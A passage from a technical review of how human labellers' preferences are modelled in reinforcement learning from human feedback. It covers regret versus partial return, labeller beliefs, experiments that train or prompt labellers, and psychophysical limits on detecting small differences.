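Suppose a labeller on the simple grid thinks the agent needs two moves for every square of progress. Five squares from the goal, the labeller expects a return of −10. Two steps towards the goal then score −2 − 6 + 10 = 2, while the step and the bump score −2 − 8 + 10 = 0. The gap is 2, compared with 1 under regret, so the chance of choosing the better segment rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The gap is larger because the labeller expects the agent to need two moves, rather than one, to make up for the bump.

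This labeller still ranks the three grid segments correctly, because the imagined agent is equally slow everywhere. The ranking can change when the agent is more likely to fail in some places than in others. The identifiability proof for regret also does not carry over to the belief-based model. It requires all optimal segments to tie for first place, but under this model one optimal segment can outscore another because the labeller expected less of the agent there.

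### A short cut along a cliff

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from the edge. Suppose the cliff road takes 6 moves and the detour 10, each move costs 1, and a fall costs 100 and ends the trip. A perfect driver gets −6 on the cliff road and −10 on the detour. A driver who makes a fatal mistake on 2% of the moves beside the cliff will fall on about 11% of trips, for an average return of about −17. The detour becomes the better choice once fatal mistakes reach about 0.7% of those moves.

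A labeller who answers by regret will prefer the turn onto the cliff road, and training will push the car towards it. That is good if the car will end up driving perfectly. If not, the car may fail to reproduce the careful driving in the clip, or may reproduce it but make a mistake just after the point where the clip stopped. But a labeller who wrongly expects falls will teach a car that could drive the cliff road perfectly to take the detour.

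For a fixed set of pairs, the paper defines the ideal belief for labellers as one that leads them to give answers that result in the best policy that training on those pairs could produce. With unlimited, error-free answers and an agent that can carry out any policy, the ideal is to assume perfect play. The ideal may be different if the answers contain errors or the agent cannot act precisely.

The paper also limits how much a wrong belief can cost. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the labeller's estimate of $Q$ and the ideal estimate, for one action in one state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which each reward shrinks for every step of delay. Then

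$$J_{\text{learned}} \ge J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted return of a policy and "best" means the best that training could produce.

In each state, training selects the action that the labeller rates highest. An error of $\delta$ changes the selection only if it is larger than the gap in value between the two actions, so the agent loses at most $\delta$ each time it takes the wrong action. Even if it does so at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most $\delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. If $\delta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the limit is 100. The loss from misjudging a close call is therefore small once, but the total can become large if the agent faces the same choice repeatedly.

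The theorem applies when labellers compare single steps and answer without random errors, and when the policy stores a separate choice for each state. If labellers misjudge several actions, the paper replaces $\delta$ with the largest error, which works if the errors fall in different states. But a labeller who overrates one action by 1 and underrates the alternative in the same state by 1 can cause a loss of nearly 2 each time. The paper gives a looser bound for answers with random errors and none for neural networks, where misjudging one state can change behaviour in others.

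The researchers then tested the idea with simulated labellers on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent acted at random some of the time, and each labeller had a correct or incorrect belief about how often this happened. The table gives the average return of the learned policies.

| Random moves the labeller expects | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
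| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The two agents that made the most random moves did best when labellers had accurate beliefs about how they would behave. Labellers who expected perfect behaviour taught these agents to walk beside the cliffs, and the agents often fell off. For the agent that made 10% of its moves at random, though, expecting perfection worked better than an accurate belief.

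The sizes of the losses also fit poorly with the paper's warning about assuming perfect play. On this grid, overestimating the agent did much less harm than underestimating it. Compared with an accurate belief, expecting perfect play from the clumsiest agent lost about 1.1 points, while expecting 30% random moves from a perfect agent lost 6.2.

### Whether beliefs change people's answers

The same researchers recruited 259 people to judge a simulated self-driving car and randomly assigned them to three groups. Before judging, one group watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and overtaking a slower car. Another group watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. The third group watched no video.

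Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In both clips of a pair, the car drove legally along the same route for the same length of time, but in one it drove faster and left less room for error. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and waited behind in the other. Participants chose the clip they preferred and rated their confidence.

Quality checks left 146 people, and the researchers randomly removed a few more so that each group had 46. They kept only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence and averaged them for each person.

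| Groups compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Crash video and good-driving video | 0.015 |
| Crash video and no video | 0.229 |
| Good-driving video and no video | 0.847 |

People who watched the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who watched the good driving did. The effect was small (a Cliff's delta of 0.31). In about 65% of random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes would favour the cautious clips more, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

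Even a small effect here is hard to explain with the regret model, because all the groups judged clips from the same collection and the best possible driving doesn't depend on which video the labeller has just watched.

But the crash video may have made people more nervous about driving in general, which would change how they weigh speed against safety without changing their opinion of this car. The researchers argue against this by citing participants' written comments on which skills the car should learn. GPT-4, a language model, rated how safe each comment made the car sound, and its ratings were lower for comments from people who had seen the crashes. Adding a group that watched crashes by a different car would have been a better test.

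The confidence filter is a problem for studying close comparisons. The researchers say that low confidence among online participants often reflects inattention, which is plausible. But low confidence also reflects uncertainty about which clip is better, and beliefs might matter most when people are uncertain.

The researchers recommend showing labellers representative samples of the agent's current behaviour before asking for comparisons. If a company showed only the agent's successes, it could steer the answers towards whatever result it wanted.

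### Learning with the wrong model

If people do judge by expectation, it matters how the program models them. Marklund and Van Roy worked out when unlimited answers would let a program recover a reward function that matches the labeller's goals. For labellers who answer by regret, Marklund and Van Roy assume that the program has an accurate model of how the world works.

| How the labeller answers | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
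|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs about the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with wrong beliefs about the world | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

In the treasure grid, a program that assumes regret can infer the wrong rewards. The labeller, who thinks the grid wraps around, keeps favouring moves to the left-hand edge. The program is given the grid's true layout, in which that edge is a dead end, and treats the labeller as having the same information, so it infers that the labeller values moving left for its own sake. A program that assumes bootstrapped return can instead attribute the preference to a mistaken expectation in $\hat{V}$, without inferring a reward for moving left. It can separate the two because $\hat{V}$ counts only for the state in which a segment ends, while rewards count at every step.

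Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if some reward function can express the labeller's goals and the labeller prefers the segment whose continuation they imagine to be better. The labeller must also believe that a segment has no permanent effect on where the agent spends its time, so the proof would not cover a labeller who believes in irreversible disasters.

They also simulated two labellers on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one believed that the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward function from both, but even on this small grid it needed about 15,000 answers to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole delivery study collected about an eighth as many. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because $\hat{V}$ then cancels out.

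The most common mismatch in practice may be a program that assumes partial return when people answer by regret. Knox and colleagues examined this case in 2023 and found it less harmful than it sounds. The program learns advantages (negative regrets) and treats them as rewards. On the simple grid, a step towards the goal gets 0, a bump gets −1 and a step away gets −2. An agent that maximises the total still walks straight to the goal, because in every state the best action gets 0 and the others get less. It also learns faster than it would from the true rewards, because each mistake lowers its reward immediately.

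The danger is that comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal whether the program's numbers are all too high or too low by the same constant. If they are all 1.5 too high, a bump earns 0.5, and the agent can keep collecting it forever without finishing. If they are too low, the agent will try to end the episode quickly, which is fine on this grid but not in a task that should continue.

Knox and colleagues compared this approach with a simpler one, in which the agent takes the action with the highest number in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs with simulated answers. In 73 of those, Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted which approach would do better, based on whether the agent could gain by going round in circles. Adding steps that earn nothing after the end of an episode moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but didn't remove the problem.

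*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes another mismatch, which arises when a dataset mixes the behaviour of good and bad agents. Suppose an expert does best after turning left at a junction, while a careless driver does best after turning right. The comparisons will favour left for the expert's clips and right for the careless driver's. If a program assumes that every clip shows an optimal driver, these comparisons contradict each other, and the program models the difference as randomness in the environment.

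Their remedy is to record which policy produced each segment and to define the regret of an action as

$$V^{\pi^*}(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\pi$ is the one that produced the segment. If $\pi$ is optimal, this reduces to the usual definition.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with data from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. With one comparison per segment, their method succeeded in 66% of attempts on average, compared with 40% for contrastive preference learning and 44% for simply imitating the preferred segments. A more elaborate method that learns a reward function averaged 58% but came out ahead on three of the six tasks. A trained program supplied all the labels, so the results show how much ignoring where segments came from hurts performance, but not whether people take it into account.

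### What SP3O asks of labellers

*SP3O*, from August 2026, asks labellers to predict only how the agent they are watching will continue. A segment's score is its discounted reward up to the last step, plus a discounted estimate of the return this agent will get from there. The estimate may be wrong by up to $\nu$.

This is enough because the method improves the policy in small steps. At each step, the labellers' answers need to show which actions would help the agent as it is now, so nobody has to know what perfect play looks like. In the cliff example, labellers should steer a clumsy driver onto the detour and change their answers once it can drive safely near the edge. They must therefore keep updating their opinion of the agent, and the program must keep collecting new answers throughout training.

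The length of the segments affects how much the labellers' guesses matter. If labellers watch $N$ steps in total, in segments of $L$ steps, then with probability $1-p$ the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/p)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

The first term grows with $L$, because there are fewer segments when each is longer. The second shrinks, because the labeller sees more and guesses less, but it shrinks slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, 96% of the labeller's error remains with segments of 5 steps and 61% with segments of 50. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the labelling budget, as the formula predicts.

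In these robot experiments, the program gave the simulated labellers the rewards that the agent went on to collect in the rest of the run, so they did not have to guess. The results are therefore little evidence about labellers who misjudge what an agent will do next, and it is far from clear that people can predict this from a clip of a few dozen steps.

### The case for keeping regret

The delivery study supports the regret model, which predicted people's answers better than partial return did. The driving study reports no such comparison for the belief-based formula. It shows, in a sample of 138 people, that a video can shift people's answers. Most of the other evidence for the rival models comes from simulated labellers. Marklund and Van Roy note that Knox and colleagues briefly explored bootstrapped return with optimal values in an appendix to their 2022 paper, but optimal values cannot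 represent mistaken beliefs.

The rival models are also harder to refute, because almost any answer makes sense given some belief. If researchers can choose the labeller's beliefs after seeing the answers, a rival model will tend to fit better than the regret model even if it is wrong. A fair test has to measure or control the beliefs separately.

These are good reasons not to abandon regret yet, but the delivery study doesn't settle the matter either. Its subjects knew the task, so their expectations were probably close to the truth, and the models make similar predictions when that is so. Marklund and Van Roy expect beliefs to matter more in complex tasks with delayed consequences that are hard to foresee. The study involved only three moves on a small grid, so it provides little evidence about such tasks.

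### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would teach people the rewards, as the delivery study did, and then tell one group that the driver never makes mistakes and another that it makes a bad decision on one move in fifty. Both groups would judge identical clips and say what they expected to happen next, so that the researchers could check whether the instructions had worked.

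The mistakes would have to be the driver's own. If ice on the road caused the slips, even the best driver would face them, and regret would already account for them.

If the outcome of each action is certain and later rewards count in full, the models differ on when the description of the driver should change people's answers.

| Pairs of clips | Regret | Bootstrapped return | Belief-based |
|---|---|---|---|
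| Same start, different ends | No change | Change | Change |
| Different starts, same end | No change | No change | Change |
| Same start, same end | No change | No change | No change |

If the answers also change in the last row, the description has altered something other than expectations, such as how much people care about safety.

In the cliff example, the regret model predicts that about 98% of people in both groups will choose the turn onto the cliff road. The belief-based model predicts 98% in the group with the perfect driver and fewer than 1% in the other group. Real answers would be noisier, but a few dozen people should be enough to detect a difference close to that size.

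## The view that training and wording can shape people's answers

An experiment like that would show which formula best describes people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead pick a formula first, then design the instructions and the screen so that people's answers follow it.

They give two reasons for working this way. First, no formula will fit people exactly, because people differ and make errors that are hard to model. Second, the formula that describes people best may not be the most useful. A researcher may want answers that follow regret because those answers identify the optimal policies. Or the researcher may want answers that follow partial return, because the program can then learn without working out optimal behaviour at every adjustment.

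Training and wording are meant to change only how labellers turn their values into a choice between two clips. Someone who wants short journeys and no crashes should still want both afterwards. Christiano and colleagues were already doing something similar in 2017 when they told labellers to judge each clip only by the events in it, in effect asking them to answer by partial return.

### Five experiments on a grid

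Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported three experiments in January 2025 and added two more for the 2026 journal version. All five use the delivery grid or a variant of it. As in the delivery study, subjects learned the rewards and practised before comparing segments. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of two groups, each with a target formula.

The targets were partial return and regret in four of the experiments. The experiment with random outcomes replaced partial return with the *change in expected return*, which adds the rewards in a segment to the improvement in the optimal value of the agent's position. This measure matches negative regret when outcomes are certain, but includes the effect of luck when they are random.

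The table shows how often subjects' answers agreed with the target formula when it picks the segment with the better score. The p-values come from a separate comparison of losses under the logistic version of each formula. For the last column, the researchers used the target formula to fit reward functions to the answers, then counted how often the resulting policies were near-optimal.

| What changed | Target formula | Subjects (target group, control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, target group | Shift in loss | Learned rewards |
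|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Number on the screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | p < 0.01 | Better |
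| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Not significant | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | p < 0.05 | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Not significant | Better |
| Question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Not significant | Better |
| Question, random outcomes | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Not significant | Mixed |

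### Putting the number on the screen

The simplest way to get people to answer by a formula is to do the calculation for them. One group saw each segment's partial return, labelled "score", while comparing two paths. A second group saw the best possible score from the start, the best possible score given the moves so far, and the difference between them, which is the regret but was labelled "opportunity cost". The control group saw only the two paths. Everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers.

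Both displays had large effects, but about a quarter of the answers in each group still did not match the numbers on the screen. Subjects could have chosen the smaller opportunity cost without looking at the van, so these mismatches must come from something other than a failure to recognise good driving, such as inattention or a view of good driving that differs from the formula.

The comparison with the control group has a flaw, though. The researchers collected a second round of pairs in which one segment ended early, for instance because the van reached its destination. These pairs made up 46% of the data in the partial return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. If they were easier to judge, they would have raised agreement in the two display groups regardless of what the screen showed. A program also needs these pairs to learn from partial return, so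 they may account for some of the improvement in the learned rewards.

A display like this isn't a practical tool, because computing regret requires the true reward function, and researchers who had that wouldn't need to ask anyone for comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept this and present the experiment as a proof of concept, meant to find out how far people's answers can move.

### Teaching the calculation

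Training is more realistic, because a person can learn a rule on a practice task and then apply it without help. In each group, ten people judged 50 pairs each, and every group judged the same 500 pairs. The pairs came from a map that had not appeared in the lessons on the formula, and both segments in a pair began on the same square.

The partial return group learned to work out the "score so far". They calculated it for three segments and got feedback, then judged three sets of six practice pairs. After the first set, they received instructions to choose the path with the higher score so far, along with a worked example. After the second, they were warned against choosing a path because the van looked likely to do well later. In the last two sets, they found out after every answer whether it was right and why.

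The regret group had similar lessons on the "biggest possible final score", which is the reward so far plus the optimal value of the final position. The lessons left out the value of the start, which cancels out when both segments begin on the same square. On the simple grid from earlier, two steps towards the goal give −2 − 3 = −5, while the step and the bump give −2 − 4 = −6.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the wording, because both changed together. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the trained groups had to say which path had the highest score so far or the highest possible final score. The trained groups were also no longer stating a preference, because their questions had a correct answer that they had to calculate.

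Agreement with regret rose from 68.8% to 75.4%, the best evidence in the paper that a method usable in practice can help people pick the better behaviour. The gain is modest, given that people had just practised the calculation with feedback and were judging behaviour on a small map with everything in view.

Subjects in the partial return group moved much further, but they agreed less with their rule. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), they rated it 4.2 on average, while the regret group rated theirs 6.3. People evidently will apply a rule that they only partly agree with. This helps researchers who want consistent data, but the answers may no longer express the labeller's own view of which behaviour is better.

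### When better agreement led to worse learning

Training people to follow partial return made the learned rewards worse, even though their answers fitted the assumed formula much better. The simple grid shows how this can happen. Its three segments have the same partial return, so a perfectly trained labeller would call them equal, and the program would learn nothing about which way to go. An untrained labeller would usually prefer the steps towards the goal. That preference is a mistake under partial return, but a very helpful one, because a program that treats such preferences as rewards often ends up with a good policy.

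Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to the choice of pairs. The delivery study had shown that a program that assumes partial return needs some pairs in which one segment ends early, and the researchers in that study picked those pairs by hand. This time, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated most segments from random moves, to be closer to ordinary practice, and only 72 of the 500 pairs had one segment that ended before the other.

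To check this explanation, they added 50 artificial pairs to each dataset. In each pair, one van reached its destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still driving after three. They generated the answers using the partial return formula with the true rewards. Learning with partial return then improved for every group and at every dataset size, while learning with regret stayed about the same. So the missing pairs were at least part of the problem. Training labellers to match the formula can raise agreement, by 22 points in this case, and still produce a worse robot.

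The paper's conclusion says that all the training interventions led to better learned rewards. Its own table of results marks this one as worse.

### Taking the lesson to a new task

In practice, researchers would have to teach the calculation on a toy task whose rewards they know and then hope that people carry it over to the real one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by giving the same lessons on the delivery grid and then switching subjects to a task in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth. Each ordinary move now lowered the score by 5, an asteroid field lowered it by 15 and a gold nugget raised it by 3. Subjects learned the new rewards before they compared any segments.

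Partial return training carried over very well to people's answers, with agreement of 86.3%. Regret training had no measurable effect on the answers, with slightly higher loss than in the control group and almost identical agreement.

The researchers suspect fatigue. Subjects in the regret group found it harder to focus than those in the partial return group (2.4 against 1.2, on a scale where 7 is "very difficult") and rated themselves worse at the calculation (4.6 against 6.0, on a scale where 7 is "very good"). Both differences were statistically significant, and neither appeared when people stayed on the task they had trained on.

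But a rating of 2.4 out of 7 hardly indicates exhaustion, and the ratings fit at least as well with the idea that the calculation was too hard. Adding up a score takes the same skill on any grid. To work out the highest possible final score, people have to find the best route from wherever the agent stops, and the new costs had changed which routes were best. Training can teach people what to estimate, but they still have to find the best route themselves, and they had learned little from the practice task about finding routes in space.

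Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest a different kind of training that encourages people to judge regret by quick intuition instead of arithmetic. They point out that untrained people already lean towards regret without calculating anything. This training seems worth trying, though nobody in these experiments received it.

The learned rewards improved in the regret group even though the answers showed no change in loss or agreement. Perhaps the answers had become more useful in a way that neither measure captures. But the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a significance test, and with ten people in each group the improvement may well be due to chance.

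### Changing only the question

The simplest intervention changes only the wording of the question and requires no training. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers wrote candidate questions and voted on them. Rejected candidates included "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?"

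Asking people about immediate outcomes shifted their answers towards partial return by about 10 points, but asking about decision-making did not significantly shift them towards regret. In the second case, the loss improved a little and agreement fell by about a point, though the paper's summary lists the result as a small improvement. Whichever question people answered, their choices still depended on how much the van's position had improved.

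So a question can make people pay less attention to the future, at least somewhat, but this one did not help them judge it better. That is what one would expect if untrained subjects were already trying to choose the better decision and sometimes getting it wrong, because telling them to look for good decisions would then add little.

The experiment with random outcomes added tunnels to the grid. A van that enters one comes out of another at random, at no extra cost. Entering a tunnel is a good bet far from the destination but a bad one close to it.

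To see why the formulas now disagree, suppose an agent on the simple grid is 12 steps from the goal, next to a one-way tunnel that leads with equal probability to a square 2 or 16 steps from the goal. Entering the tunnel takes one move, so the agent can expect −1 − 9 = −10, which is better than −12 for walking.

| What the agent does | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Enters and comes out 2 steps from the goal | +7 | 0 |
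| Takes one step towards the goal on foot | −2 | 2 |
| Enters and comes out 16 steps from the goal | −7 | 0 |

A labeller who judges by regret must prefer the unlucky trip through the tunnel to the walk. Agreement with regret was lower in the group asked about decision-making (61.2%) than in the comparison group (65.9%), though the difference was not significant. The question should have been most useful for this choice, because it asks people to ignore how things turned out.

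The question meant to encourage answers based on change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?" It didn't significantly shift answers towards that target either, but it significantly reduced the loss under regret, which the researchers hadn't predicted. This could be a real effect of asking people to imagine taking the path themselves, or a chance result among many tests. The learned rewards improved with this question, but with the decision-making question, they improved only when the program had larger sets of answers.

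### Conformity and accuracy

All these experiments measure *conformity*, which is how closely people's answers follow a chosen formula. *Accuracy* is how often people pick the behaviour that is actually better. Training people to use partial return raised their conformity to it, but following partial return makes them less accurate when they compare a van driving away from its destination with one driving towards it.

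For regret, the two come closer together. If the better behaviour is the one with less regret, and the subjects are using the rewards they learned, then agreement with regret *is* accuracy. (Conformity to the logistic version is still something else, since a labeller who chooses wrongly 27% of the time at a regret gap of 1 may be following that formula perfectly.)

Read this way, the regret rows of the table are fairly discouraging. Accuracy rose by 20 points when the answer was on the screen and by 7 points after training on the same task, but it didn't rise in the other three experiments. These averages, like the losses in the delivery study, mix easy pairs with close ones, so the 7-point gain could come entirely from fewer careless answers on easy pairs.

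Training was also easier on these tasks than it would often be on others. A computer can find the best route on a small grid, so the researchers could tell subjects after each practice pair whether they were right. Nobody can give such feedback on a backflip or a long piece of research unless they already know what the best version looks like. Teaching on a toy task avoids this problem, but the regret training failed to change people's answers when it was done this way.

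### How the researchers reply

In the display, training and question experiments, each formula had its lowest loss in the group meant to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the interventions therefore did more than teach people about the rewards, since a group that only understood the rewards better should have had the lowest loss under both formulas. They had also already excluded anyone who didn't understand the task.

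This reply shows that better understanding can't be the whole explanation, though it could be part of one, as the researchers acknowledge. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The numbers are small, but learning to work out the best possible score may have taught people the task as well as the formula. If so, the comparison probably understates the effect of the training, because the control group contains only the better half of its recruits.

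Another reply is that the results for regret were weak because untrained subjects already leaned towards it, which left the interventions less room to move them. In all four experiments that compared the two formulas, the control groups' answers did agree with regret more often than with partial return, by between 7 and 15 points. No group in any experiment agreed with regret more than 75.8% of the time, even with the number on the screen, so a control group at 72.9% may have had little room to rise.

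The researchers go further and say that in the spaceship task, untrained people conformed to regret more closely than trained people conformed to partial return. This is true when conformity is measured by loss but not when it is measured by agreement, which was 72.9% for the untrained group under regret and 86.3% for the trained group under partial return.

Ties may explain the difference. Segments with the same number of ordinary moves often have the same partial return, so a well-trained labeller will answer "same". As in the delivery study, every such answer adds to the loss, even when the formula predicted a tie. If ties are the explanation, the loss understates how closely people trained in partial return followed it. The control groups still support the claim that people naturally lean towards regret, but whether they do so more strongly than trained people follow partial return depends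 on which measure one uses.

### How much ten people can show

Each group had nine or ten people, except in the display experiment. The statistical tests treat several hundred answers as independent, but each person gave about 50 of them. If one subject in a group of ten misunderstands the lesson or gets bored, that affects a tenth of the group's data.

In the question experiment, asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points. Two people out of nine going from 50% agreement to 100% would be enough to produce that. The effect is plausible, and it is in the expected direction, but a p-value below 0.05 overstates the evidence for it. (Some of the printed p-values are also odd. For the rise from 60.0% to 86.3% in the spaceship task, the appendix gives 0.049, when a test on several hundred answers per group would give a far smaller number.)

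The researchers chose 500 pairs because it was the smallest sample in which the effect of the *display* was always clear. Changing a few words in a question probably influences people less than showing them the answer, so 500 pairs may be too few to detect the effect of the wording. The failures to influence people towards regret are therefore weak evidence that it can't be done.

The question experiment also excluded 33 of its 60 participants, and the number excluded from the display experiment is unknown because the record was lost. A company that hired labellers in bulk and kept them all might see smaller effects, or larger ones if its labellers had more to learn.

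### Answers as survey measurements

If a few words can move people's answers, it becomes harder to think of those answers as readings of a fixed preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and describe preference modelling as a kind of survey design. They cite D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, who make the case at length for language models. (Booth is an author of both papers.)

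D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that collecting human feedback is partly survey research and partly content moderation, because the answers determine what a system may say. They say current practices fall short as surveys in several ways, including construct validity, which is whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. They also object that companies tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements, so the result reflects the company's norms as well as the raters' preferences.

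The claim that training leaves people's values alone is easy to make about the delivery grid, because the researchers supplied the values along with the instructions and no subject had a prior opinion about what a coin was worth. The claim is harder to defend when labellers bring their own values, since an instruction to judge only immediate outcomes could exclude something they care about without anyone noticing. The subjects who followed partial return while only half agreeing with it are a small sign of this problem.

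The constructive response is to treat each question as a measure of something different and record which question people answered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting several sets of answers under different formulas and combining them. In the lottery example, a program given both sets would learn that winning beats losing and that buying the ticket was a mistake.

More basically, people may not have a preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, made up preferences on the spot from contextual cues, or understood the same question differently. They place answers on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which carry no information, to genuine preferences. In two datasets used for language models, they found that inconsistency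 leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem is common in judgements about values, such as whether something is harmful. Comparing two routes is different, since one of them really is shorter. But a labeller who can't see which one is shorter and chooses anyway gives an answer much like a non-attitude. Purely random guesses would only add noise, but if people who can't tell tend to choose the van that finishes closer to the goal, or the one with the coin, the program will learn that habit as if it were a preference.

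People's answers also depend on what they think the answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, both get nothing. Some participants knew that their choices would train an AI to make proposals, and they changed their behaviour to teach it to be fair, whether or not they stood to benefit. The effect appeared across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to Washington University in St. Louis, where the researchers work. It persisted when people played again after learning that their choices would no longer train anything.

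This might help someone who wants labellers to teach a system well. A person who thinks about the lesson may look past a lucky outcome and reward the better decision, as judging by regret requires. But *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) found little sign of such planning. Participants in three further experiments could have earned more, now and later, by accepting unfair offers and so training the AI to accept them too. They rejected the offers instead, which suggests intuition more than strategy. Kool had already said of the earlier result, in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

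Rejecting a stingy offer is very different from comparing two clips of a van, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over. The five grid experiments varied what people saw, learned and read, but not what they believed would happen to their answers. A labeller who thinks a robot will learn from their next click might punish a small mistake they would otherwise let pass, or punish a sensible risk because it looks like a bad example.

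## How small a difference people can see, and when it matters

A labeller who cannot see which of two routes is shorter may still give an answer, and accounts of how labellers choose differ on how informative that answer is. The regret theorem holds even if labellers make many mistakes, but only if they choose the better segment more than half the time, however small the difference. Psychologists have studied how well people detect small differences since the nineteenth century, mostly with weights, lights and sounds.

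### Thresholds and smooth curves

The German physiologist Ernst Weber had people compare weights and looked for the smallest difference they could reliably notice, which psychologists now call the *just noticeable difference*. He found that this difference grows roughly in proportion to the weights. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 would need a difference of about 20 grams when comparing weights of around a kilogram.

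In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a general account of comparison, the law of comparative judgment. It also covers things with no physical scale, such as how extreme a statement about capital punishment is. Thurstone supposed that each item makes an impression that varies randomly around a typical value, and that people choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version,

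$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the spread of the impressions and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This curve has almost the same shape as the logistic one. On both curves, even a tiny difference tips the odds slightly, so it leaves some trace in the answers if there are enough of them.

The just noticeable difference is then a point chosen for convenience on a smooth curve. Psychologists often place it where people choose correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. Under the logistic formula, this corresponds to a gap of about 1.1. One wasted move on the simple grid creates a gap of 1, so the probability of a correct choice is 0.73, just below that point.

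In 1956, the American psychologist Duncan Luce described preferences with a fixed threshold, which he called *semiorders*. A person is indifferent between two things unless their scores differ by more than the threshold, in which case they prefer the one with the higher score. This means indifference need not be transitive. Someone might not care about the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, or between 8 and 9, but still prefer 9 grams to 7.

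On the grid, two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, a step and a bump have a regret of 1, and two bumps have a regret of 2. A labeller with a threshold of 1.5 would call the first two segments equal and the last two equal, but would prefer the two steps to the two bumps. The table shows how often this labeller would choose the better segment if they had to guess whenever they could not tell which was better.

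| Gap in regret | Logistic labeller | Labeller with a threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 50% |

Real thresholds are surely not this sharp. If the threshold varies with the labeller's attention, the share of correct choices rises gradually from 50% to 100% as the gap grows. But when the gap is smaller than the lowest threshold, labellers still do no better than chance.

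The logistic formula also conflicts with Weber's finding, because it depends only on the absolute difference between the options. It gives the same 73% chance of picking the shorter trip whether the trips take 5 and 6 moves or 100 and 101. People probably couldn't tell 100 moves from 101 that reliably unless the screen showed a counter.

### What labellers miss

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge clips of behaviour when the difference is small. Labellers watched 1.5-second clips of simulated robots that walk or run and chose the clip that better achieved the robot's goal. Their choices matched the ranking by true return less often as the difference in return shrank. The paper shows the match rates only as a graph.

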